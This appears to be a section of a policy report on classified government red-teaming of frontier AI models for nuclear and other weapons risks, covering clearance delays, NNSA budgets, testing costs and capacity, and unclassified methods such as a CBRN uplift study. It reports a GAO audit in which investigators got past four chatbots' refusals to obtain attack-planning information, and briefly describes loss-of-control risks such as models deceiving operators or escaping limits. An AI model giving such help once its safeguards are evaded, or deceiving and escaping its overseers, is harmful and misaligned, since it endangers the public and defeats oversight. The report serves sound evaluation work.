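The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics FY2026-Q3* shows that investigation times for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, fell from 157 days to 60 for the fastest 90%. But the number of pending investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, which may lengthen the wait again. For defence contractors, the decision now takes longer than the investigation, 126 days against 97 in Top Secret cases, so speeding up investigations alone would not help much.

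The NNSA does not require a new background review for applicants who hold a current clearance from another federal agency. A developer that has hired former intelligence or military staff could therefore supply cleared advisers sooner than one that starts with engineers straight from university. But the Department of Energy order on clearances mainly covers the department's own employees and contractors, so these advisers would normally also need a contract with the department.

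About 80% of federal workers who undergo vetting can start work after a preliminary check, according to incomplete data. A new tester could spend the months waiting for clearance writing unclassified questions or building software. Delay is a bigger problem than refusal, since a defence official told the March meeting that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably.

Testers who need intelligence reports also need approval for access to sensitive compartmented information. An Air Force pilot program cut the processing time for this step by 60% to 80%, and a Defense Department official said it recovered about $100 million a year in lost working time. That figure covers a very large workforce, but delays would be worse for a small team, which might have only one person who understands a given type of weapon.

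### The fiscal 2027 request

The people who test models for nuclear risk appear to work mainly under a part of the NNSA called Nuclear Threat Science, which studies how improvised, stolen or foreign nuclear weapons might work and how to disable them. The Department of Energy calls it the NNSA's lead for understanding how AI is changing the threat from weapons of mass destruction. It is part of a larger budget line for counterterrorism and incident response, which would grow by 29% in the fiscal year that began in October 2026 if Congress approved the request.

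| Budget line, in millions of dollars | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Emergency Support Team | 268.0 | 321.4 | +53.4 |
| Nuclear Threat Science | 148.0 | 200.1 | +52.1 |
| Nuclear forensics | 62.9 | 83.3 | +20.4 |
| Counterterrorism facilities | 5.0 | 26.5 | +21.5 |
| Incident preparedness | 14.5 | 19.3 | +4.9 |
| Emergency management | 33.1 | 35.0 | +1.9 |
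| Whole counterterrorism and incident response line | 531.5 | 685.6 | +154.1 |

One stated aim of the request is to "develop and retain experts" in nuclear science who can evaluate frontier models "at appropriate classification levels". The department also wants to extend its framework for assessing how AI improves adversaries' nuclear capabilities, and to inform decision-makers about the effects of both open-source and proprietary language models. This is the strongest public evidence that the NNSA intended to keep testing models after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, though it does not show whose models the agency would test.

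No published figure isolates the cost of evaluating AI models. The $200.1 million for Nuclear Threat Science also pays for experiments with explosives and nuclear materials, assessments of new reactor designs, and classified exchanges with Britain and France. In explaining the increase for counterterrorism work, the department mentions AI once, in connection with tools that could undermine the standards for protecting information, so even the $52.1 million increase is not an estimate of what the NNSA spends on testing AI models. The tables by laboratory show that Lawrence Livermore's share of the counterterrorism money would rise from $98.1 million to $127.4 million and Los Alamos's from $89.0 million to $115.5 million, but they do not divide the money by subject.

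The department plans much slower growth after 2027, with funding for Nuclear Threat Science rising by about 2% a year to $216.6 million in fiscal 2031. If the number of models worth testing grows faster than that, the NNSA will have to test each one more cheaply or take money from its other threat work.

The stated aim includes retaining staff. Someone who understands both weapons physics and language models could probably earn more at an AI company, although the department does not give this as its concern. In the same request, it says the country no longer has a large group of laboratory staff with hands-on experience of nuclear weapons development and testing. It plans to spend $4.5 million of its nonproliferation money on a graduate fellowship programme, but new graduates will take years to acquire the judgement that a red teamer needs.

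The growth in counterterrorism spending comes with cuts elsewhere, because the nonproliferation budget as a whole would rise by only 1%, to $2.39 billion. Spending on securing radioactive sources would fall from $258.0 million to $193.1 million, and spending on detecting nuclear smuggling from $181.3 million to $136.5 million. The department says that foreign partners will pay a larger share and that it is concentrating on the most effective work. Testing AI models probably accounts for a small part of the counterterrorism increase, though sceptics could object that the money would do more good protecting radioactive material such as caesium in hospitals.

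Funding for using AI is also separate from funding for testing it. In 2025 Congress gave the NNSA $115 million to speed up its nuclear missions with AI, several times the whole modernization award. That money may buy computers that testers could later borrow, but it does not fund tests of what a commercial model would tell a member of the public.

### An illustrative budget

No cost figure has been published, so this rough estimate assumes that a laboratory assigns ten cleared people to test frontier models full time: weapons scientists, specialists in terrorism and foreign programmes, software engineers and a classification reviewer. It also assumes that each costs $500,000 a year, including salary, benefits, security and laboratory overheads. No laboratory has confirmed this rate, and the true one may be a few hundred thousand dollars higher or lower.

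The team would cost $5 million a year. If it tested 12 models a year, testing each would cost about $420,000, excluding computing. That figure would be about $290,000 if each team member cost $350,000 a year, and about $580,000 if each cost $700,000.

The number of models matters more than the rate. Ten people who each work 220 days a year have 2,200 days to divide among the models they test.

| Models a year | Staff cost per model | Working days per model |
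|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.25 million | 550 |
| 12 | About $420,000 | 183 |
| 24 | About $210,000 | 92 |

The cost per model falls only because staff spend less time on each one. How much time they need depends on the kind of testing. Ten people could put a fixed list of questions to a new model in a day or two, but red teamers need time to learn how a particular model responds, and reviewers need time to read the transcripts.

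Computing costs less than staff if the testers can rent it. Suppose a secure cloud charged $10 an hour for each chip. Running 16 chips around the clock for 30 days would cost about $115,000. Twelve such months would cost about $1.4 million and bring the yearly total to $6.4 million, or roughly $530,000 a model. The yearly total is about 3% of the request for Nuclear Threat Science and 12% of the increase. If a laboratory had to buy a dedicated machine instead, it could spend several years' worth of the staff budget before testing began.

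The first year would be the most expensive. If all ten people were new and waited 144 to 174 days for a Q clearance, the laboratory would pay $2.0 million to $2.4 million for staff who could not yet see a classified answer. If they waited 243 days, as defence contractors now do, it would pay $3.3 million. Borrowing cleared scientists from the weapons programme avoids the wait, but their normal work then falls behind, and no budget line records the delay.

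The calculation also leaves out the developer's costs. Its engineers would have to prepare the weights, adapt the software to a closed system and explain how to get the best performance from the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have already done some of this, with wealthy cloud partners or with a famous laboratory as the customer. A smaller company might spend as much preparing its model as the government spends running the test.

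## Whether classified testing can extend to more developers and more risks

A team of ten people with security clearances could probably test a dozen models a year for nuclear risk. Testing models from every leading developer, and for dangers other than nuclear weapons, would take many more people, unless testers without clearances can do much of the work.

### The arrangements so far

Federal agencies and developers have worked together in five main ways since 2024.

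| Who tests | Where | Developers | Risk | Voluntary? | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA | Amazon's Top Secret cloud | Anthropic | Nuclear and radiological | Yes | No results, only test figures for the classifier |
| Los Alamos scientists, as users | Venado, a classified supercomputer | OpenAI | No known risk test | Yes | General descriptions of the research |
| Los Alamos and OpenAI | An unclassified biology laboratory | OpenAI | Biological | Yes | A full paper on ten participants |
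| CAISI | Not stated; the agreements allow classified sites | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI; also DeepSeek's open-weight models | Cyber, biological, chemical and others | Yes, though DeepSeek's consent was unnecessary | Some reports on models, until mid-2026 |
| NSA, under Executive Order 14409 | Not stated | None named | Cyber | Handing over a model is voluntary; the NSA's label is not | The order, but not the framework or any result |

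The NNSA has the longest record with a single developer, while CAISI has worked with the most developers. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan* excerpts a WIRED interview in which Marina Favaro of Anthropic said the NNSA kept red teaming "successive Claude models" after the first deployment. Each repeat test should take the agency less work than the first, because the agreement, the computer and the testers are already in place. Testing a second developer's models would mean arranging most of these again.

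CAISI's five partners have offered it different things, which the security news site teiss listed in May 2026. Anthropic had given the centre public and unreleased models, along with documents on their known weak points. Google DeepMind promised its "proprietary models" and data. OpenAI was working with the centre on GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model for defensive security work. Microsoft said it would help build shared datasets and workflows, but named no models. A red teamer could do far more with Anthropic's offer than with Microsoft's.

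Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would test the models in classified environments, a stronger claim than NIST made in its own announcement.

### Which developers could join now

Most leading American developers now have access to classified networks through the Pentagon. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that will deploy AI there: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is listed as an AI developer because it now includes xAI, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). The networks are Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 handles information up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

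OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI are on both the Pentagon's list and CAISI's, so they are the obvious next candidates for nuclear tests. Their staff will learn how to install and support a model on a closed network. OpenAI is probably closest, since Los Alamos already has the weights of o3. But the Pentagon's agreements concern military use and don't require anyone to test the models. They also don't permit the processing of Restricted Data, which needs the DOE's permission.

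Anthropic is not on the Pentagon's list, although it has the most experience of classified nuclear tests. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) described signs of a reconciliation that spring, after the White House chief of staff met Dario Amodei and Trump called a deal "possible". But by September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Meta, which also trains frontier models, is on neither list.

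### What a newcomer would face

Small companies can be included. Reflection, which DW describes as a start-up that makes open-source AI, is on the Pentagon's list with Google and Microsoft. A newcomer most urgently needs a host with an approved computer and suitable chips. Amazon says it plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing capacity for its government, Secret and Top Secret customers, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data*. Amazon announced this target at a sales event, but even a fraction of the investment would ease the shortage of chips on secret networks.

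Even with hosting arranged, a company would still have to negotiate with the laboratories. The NNSA has shown some interest in new partners. It asked model developers, cloud providers, think tanks and universities for ideas on building and running AI in classified settings, with replies due by January 23, 2026. The request's main topics included partnership terms but not testing commercial models for dangerous knowledge. A newcomer would probably do better to sign with CAISI first and hope that a DOE scientist joins the evaluation through the TRAINS Taskforce.

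A foreign developer would face a harder choice because it would have to give its most valuable files to another country's nuclear weapons agency. It would learn very little in return, since the Atomic Energy Act lets the United States share Restricted Data with other countries only under formal agreements. France's Mistral could more sensibly ask its own government, which has nuclear weapons and experts with the relevant knowledge. A Chinese company is very unlikely to volunteer, and the NNSA would be just as unlikely to trust a private copy of a model that the company supplied.

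### Open-weight models

Most of these obstacles disappear when a company publishes a model's weights, because a laboratory can then test the model for as long as it likes without signing an agreement with the company. This is the only practical way for American laboratories to test most Chinese models.

However, the test comes too late to change the release. If the NNSA found that a published model gave real help with a weapon, officials could still guard fissile material more closely. They would have to keep the finding secret, since anyone with the weights could use the NNSA's grades, if they were published, to check the model's answers.

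Testing open-weight models would also make the tests of closed models more meaningful. A capable open-weight model is available to every attacker, so it belongs in the baseline for measuring uplift. If a new version of Claude helped attackers no more than the best downloadable model, restricting the new version would protect very little. The NNSA could establish this baseline without any company's permission, though it has not said whether it has tried.

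### How many tests would run at once

The average number of tests under way at once is the number of releases a year multiplied by the length of a test in years. If developers release 24 models a year and testing each one for a single risk, such as nuclear weapons, takes 30 days, about two tests (24 × 30/365) would be under way at once. Testing every model in four domains (nuclear and radiological, biological, chemical, and cyber) would mean about eight.

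| Releases a year | 30-day tests: one domain | 30-day tests: four domains | 90-day tests: one domain | 90-day tests: four domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 24 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| 48 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 47 |

The figure of 24 is an assumption. No agency publishes a count of frontier releases, and any count depends on whether it includes minor updates and special versions such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. As a rough check, CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations between its first agreements in August 2024 and May 2026, or about 23 a year. It may have evaluated some models more than once and missed others, but 24 is probably the right order of magnitude. The agreements also provide for assessments after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, and those would add to the testing load.

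Averages understate the staff needed because companies do not space their releases evenly. If 24 releases a year came at random and each test took 30 days, more than two tests would be under way about a third of the time. To start nearly every test on time, a laboratory would need capacity for four tests at once. With 90-day tests it would need capacity for about ten, although the average under way would be six. Real releases may be more bunched than this, because developers tend to respond to each other's launches.

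Biden's memorandum and Trump's cyber order both specify 30 days, but neither explains why that should be enough. Ten people testing 24 models a year could spend about 90 person-days on each model, which is rather little for red teaming.

The cost looks manageable for a weapons agency but very large for the Commerce Department. At the assumed $500,000 a person, ten testers in each of the four domains would cost $20 million a year. CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, receives $10 million a year in total, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In May, Chris Fall, then its director, said the new agreements would help it "scale our work in the public interest", MeriTalk reported.

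### Which risks need secrets

Testers need secret information mainly when answers can't be checked publicly. Nobody can test a warhead design by building it, so a grader must already know the answer, and the law restricts that knowledge to the DOE and organizations connected to it. By contrast, anyone can see whether hacking software breaks into a test computer.

| Risk | What the government keeps secret | Main holders | Who is known to test |
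|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most weapon designs and the critical steps in making the material | DOE | NNSA |
| Radiological | Some details, such as the limits of detectors | DOE and other security agencies | NNSA, some developers |
| Biological | Threat intelligence and some defensive research | Homeland Security, the Pentagon, intelligence agencies | Developers, CAISI, Los Alamos |
| Chemical | Threat intelligence and some weapons know-how | Homeland Security, the Pentagon, intelligence agencies | Developers, CAISI |
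| Cyber | Unrepaired software flaws and the NSA's own techniques | NSA | CAISI and developers; the NSA has a mandate |
| Loss of control | Very little | Developers hold most of what testers need | Developers and outside evaluators |

Testing AI models for biological and chemical risks depends on secret information less than testing for nuclear weapons risks does, but more than testing for hacking risks. Scientists publish most of what they know about germs and toxic chemicals, and no law makes that knowledge secret from the start. Researchers can also check some answers with harmless substitutes, as Los Alamos did with its bacteria. Secrets matter most for judging what an attacker would actually try. For example, a cleared analyst may know that a terrorist group abandoned a method because one step kept failing. A chatbot that solved that step would worry the analyst far more than it would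 worry a biologist without clearance.

Biden's staff evidently had not decided how far classified testing should go. The 2024 White House memorandum told planners to consider the "scope, scale, and priority" of the tests and asked Homeland Security to advise on whether particular tests were feasible.

Testers can learn a great deal about a model's cyber risk from flaws that software makers have already fixed, provided those flaws were not in its training data. The NSA's secrets allow a harder test of whether a model can find flaws that the agency knows about and the public does not. This test matters most once a model has solved all the public tasks, because they no longer show how much better it is than the last one.

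Loss of control means that a model deceives its operators, escapes their limits or pursues aims they did not give it. Studying this requires access to the model and a record of what it did, both of which belong to the developer, so classified government information adds almost nothing. The testing methods are also still immature. Sayash Kapoor, who has researched how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that checking whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step.

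The national laboratories could still help test for loss of control, because a closed computer is a good place to run a model that might try to escape. An agent on an isolated network cannot break into another company's servers, though it could damage the machine it runs on. For these tests the laboratories would mainly provide secure facilities, and most testers would not need access to weapons data.

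### What testers can learn without clearances

The largest published test covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons used no classified information. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights recruited 527 people with limited knowledge of the subjects. Each participant played an attacker with a set target and budget, and wrote a plan. One group had only a search engine, another also had an unreleased frontier model, and a third worked without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second.

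Four to six graders scored each plan without knowing whether the model had helped. Some were technical experts, and others had backgrounds in terrorism research, the military or law enforcement. Gupta and colleagues decided in advance to call the uplift material only if, for both new and revised plans, the model raised a score by at least 10% of its scale and chance was an unlikely explanation.

| Scenario | Cases in which graders rated the model's instruction as expert level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon or material | Material uplift? |
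|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The study found material uplift only in the radiological part, where a tester needs few secrets. A company, a university or CAISI could repeat that part without involving the NNSA. In response to the result, Amazon added training examples to counter the kinds of help the study had found and updated its content filter. The model then fell below the thresholds in a second test.

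In the nuclear scenario, a smuggler with $75,000 had to obtain nuclear material and carry it across a border, so the result shows nothing about whether the model could help someone design a bomb. Testing smuggling was a reasonable choice, since getting the material is the main obstacle to building a bomb and the graders could judge a smuggling plan without Restricted Data. But a reader who saw only "nuclear: no" in the results might take it as reassurance about weapon design.

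A model can know a subject very well and still add little to what its users could find for themselves. In 69% of the chemical cases, graders thought the model taught like an expert, yet its users' plans were not materially better than those of people with a search engine. OpenAI's nuclear questions, and any classified list the NNSA might write, measure a model's knowledge, so a high score may not mean that the model would help users much.

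The study has several weaknesses. Nobody carried out the plans, so the chances of success are experts' guesses. Amazon tested its own model and did not name it. The standard for material uplift was strict, so a model that greatly helped people write new plans but not revise old ones would not have met it. With about 45 people in most groups, the study could easily miss a modest effect.

Cleared experts could adapt this design by having novices write their plans on ordinary computers, some with a commercial model and some without. NNSA staff could then grade the plans in a secure room and keep the scores secret. The novices would need no clearance because nobody would tell them what they got right. The laboratory would have to stop them well short of a detailed weapon design, since a good enough plan would be classified. Even with that limit, the test would directly measure how much the model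 helped the novices.

Safeguards are even easier to test in the open. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes how GAO investigators secretly tested the public versions of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in the spring of 2026. They used two to plan an attack with explosives and two to plan an attack on the electricity grid. All four at first refused some requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past these defences and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing.

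GAO did not need the companies' consent, and it published its findings but withheld the prompts. It agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the companies. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience and had no comparison group, so the audit cannot show how much the chatbots helped. It does show that public safeguards can fail against a determined user, which makes it more important to know what the models can do without them.

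Some public tests with "nuclear" in their names don't measure knowledge of weapons. Scale AI's *Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), written with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, for example, examines how models answer questions about nuclear policy, which is relevant to officials who might ask a chatbot for advice.

### Lawrence Livermore's testbeds

Lawrence Livermore already tests AI for a purpose other than weapons risk. Users attack AI models on its Mjölnir testbed to find their weaknesses. The lab developed Mjölnir with CESER, the DOE office that protects the energy sector from cyberattack. FedScoop reported that the results let users directly compare which model is more robust and "by what margin".

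A second testbed, Stormbreaker, followed in July 2026. It tests language models and AI agents in simulated power systems and the computers that control physical equipment. CESER (2026) explains that a fixed set of questions is not enough because an AI system's performance depends on its instructions, tools and surroundings as well as the model, and an ordinary benchmark changes only the model. Stormbreaker's users can vary the instructions, tools or surroundings one at a time and measure the difference. They can also make a task harder in steps until the model fails.

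Both methods would improve a nuclear test. Testing Claude with and without documents and other tools would show how much they add to the help it gives. Making tasks harder in steps would give testers more warning than a pass mark would, because they could see a new model approaching a dangerous level before it got there.

Electricity companies, grid operators, suppliers and laboratories can all ask to use Stormbreaker. These users do much of the testing themselves, so the number of models tested does not depend on how many red teamers Livermore employs. The NNSA cannot hand testing to developers in this way, because their engineers may not learn which answers about a warhead were correct, whereas a utility's engineers are entitled to know how their own system failed. CESER has published no scores for named models, so outsiders can judge the testbeds' design but not their results.

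### Ways to test more

Shared automated tests would save the most labour. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a similar service for ordinary abilities, in which NIST grades models on unreleased data so that developers cannot train on the questions. The NNSA could keep a list of nuclear questions in its cloud for Secret Restricted Data and run it on every new model. The main objection, based on Amazon's chemical result, is that a high score shows knowledge but may not mean uplift. Free-form answers also need a grader. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI systems could grade the answers first and human experts could check the scores, though someone would first have to show that the AI grades match the experts'.

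Another approach is to compare models' scores on unclassified and classified questions, as Los Alamos could do with its copy of o3. If the two scores rose and fell together across a few models, developers could use the unclassified questions alone for most releases. If only one release in four needed a full 90-day test, the average number of tests under way in each domain would fall from six to about 1.5.

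It is hard to show that scores on the classified and unclassified tests move together. With five models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.88 (1 is a perfect match) before a tester could rule out chance at the usual 5% level. With 12 models, it would have to reach about 0.58. Even then, the correlation might only reflect general ability, since newer models are better at nearly everything and their nuclear physics scores would rise along with their French grammar scores. The unclassified test needs to catch a model that is unusually good at weapons work for its general ability. A laboratory could check this by training an open-weight model further on specialised public texts about nuclear engineering and seeing whether its scores changed on both tests. The laboratories would have to repeat the check, because developers might in time train their models to do well or badly on the public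 version.

Giving third parties security clearances would increase the number of people who can do classified testing. Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, to appoint research centres such as MITRE as assessors, would work for cyber risk and probably for chemical and biological risk. It would help much less with warheads, because the people with the relevant knowledge already work for the weapons laboratories. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both promoted the work of private evaluation firms, but the Associated Press pointed out that AI companies can limit these firms' access or stop using them. A clearance would let a firm see government secrets but would not give it a right to access the model.

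Another bottleneck is the vague reports that companies receive after a test. Faster security clearances for their staff would address this. Biden's memorandum encouraged agencies to speed up clearances, but only to fill the government's own shortage of AI specialists. Extending this to companies would help where a few cleared engineers at each developer could discuss the findings with the laboratory in detail. However, many employees of AI companies are not US citizens, and clearances normally go to citizens.

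A cleared engineer would also have trouble using what she learned. She could not describe the problem to most of her colleagues or use the classified answers in training. She could still suggest changes, for example that the model refuse a much wider range of metallurgy questions, without saying which ones had worried the laboratory. Her colleagues would have to trust her that the change was needed, and a competitor without a cleared engineer would have no reason to trust her.
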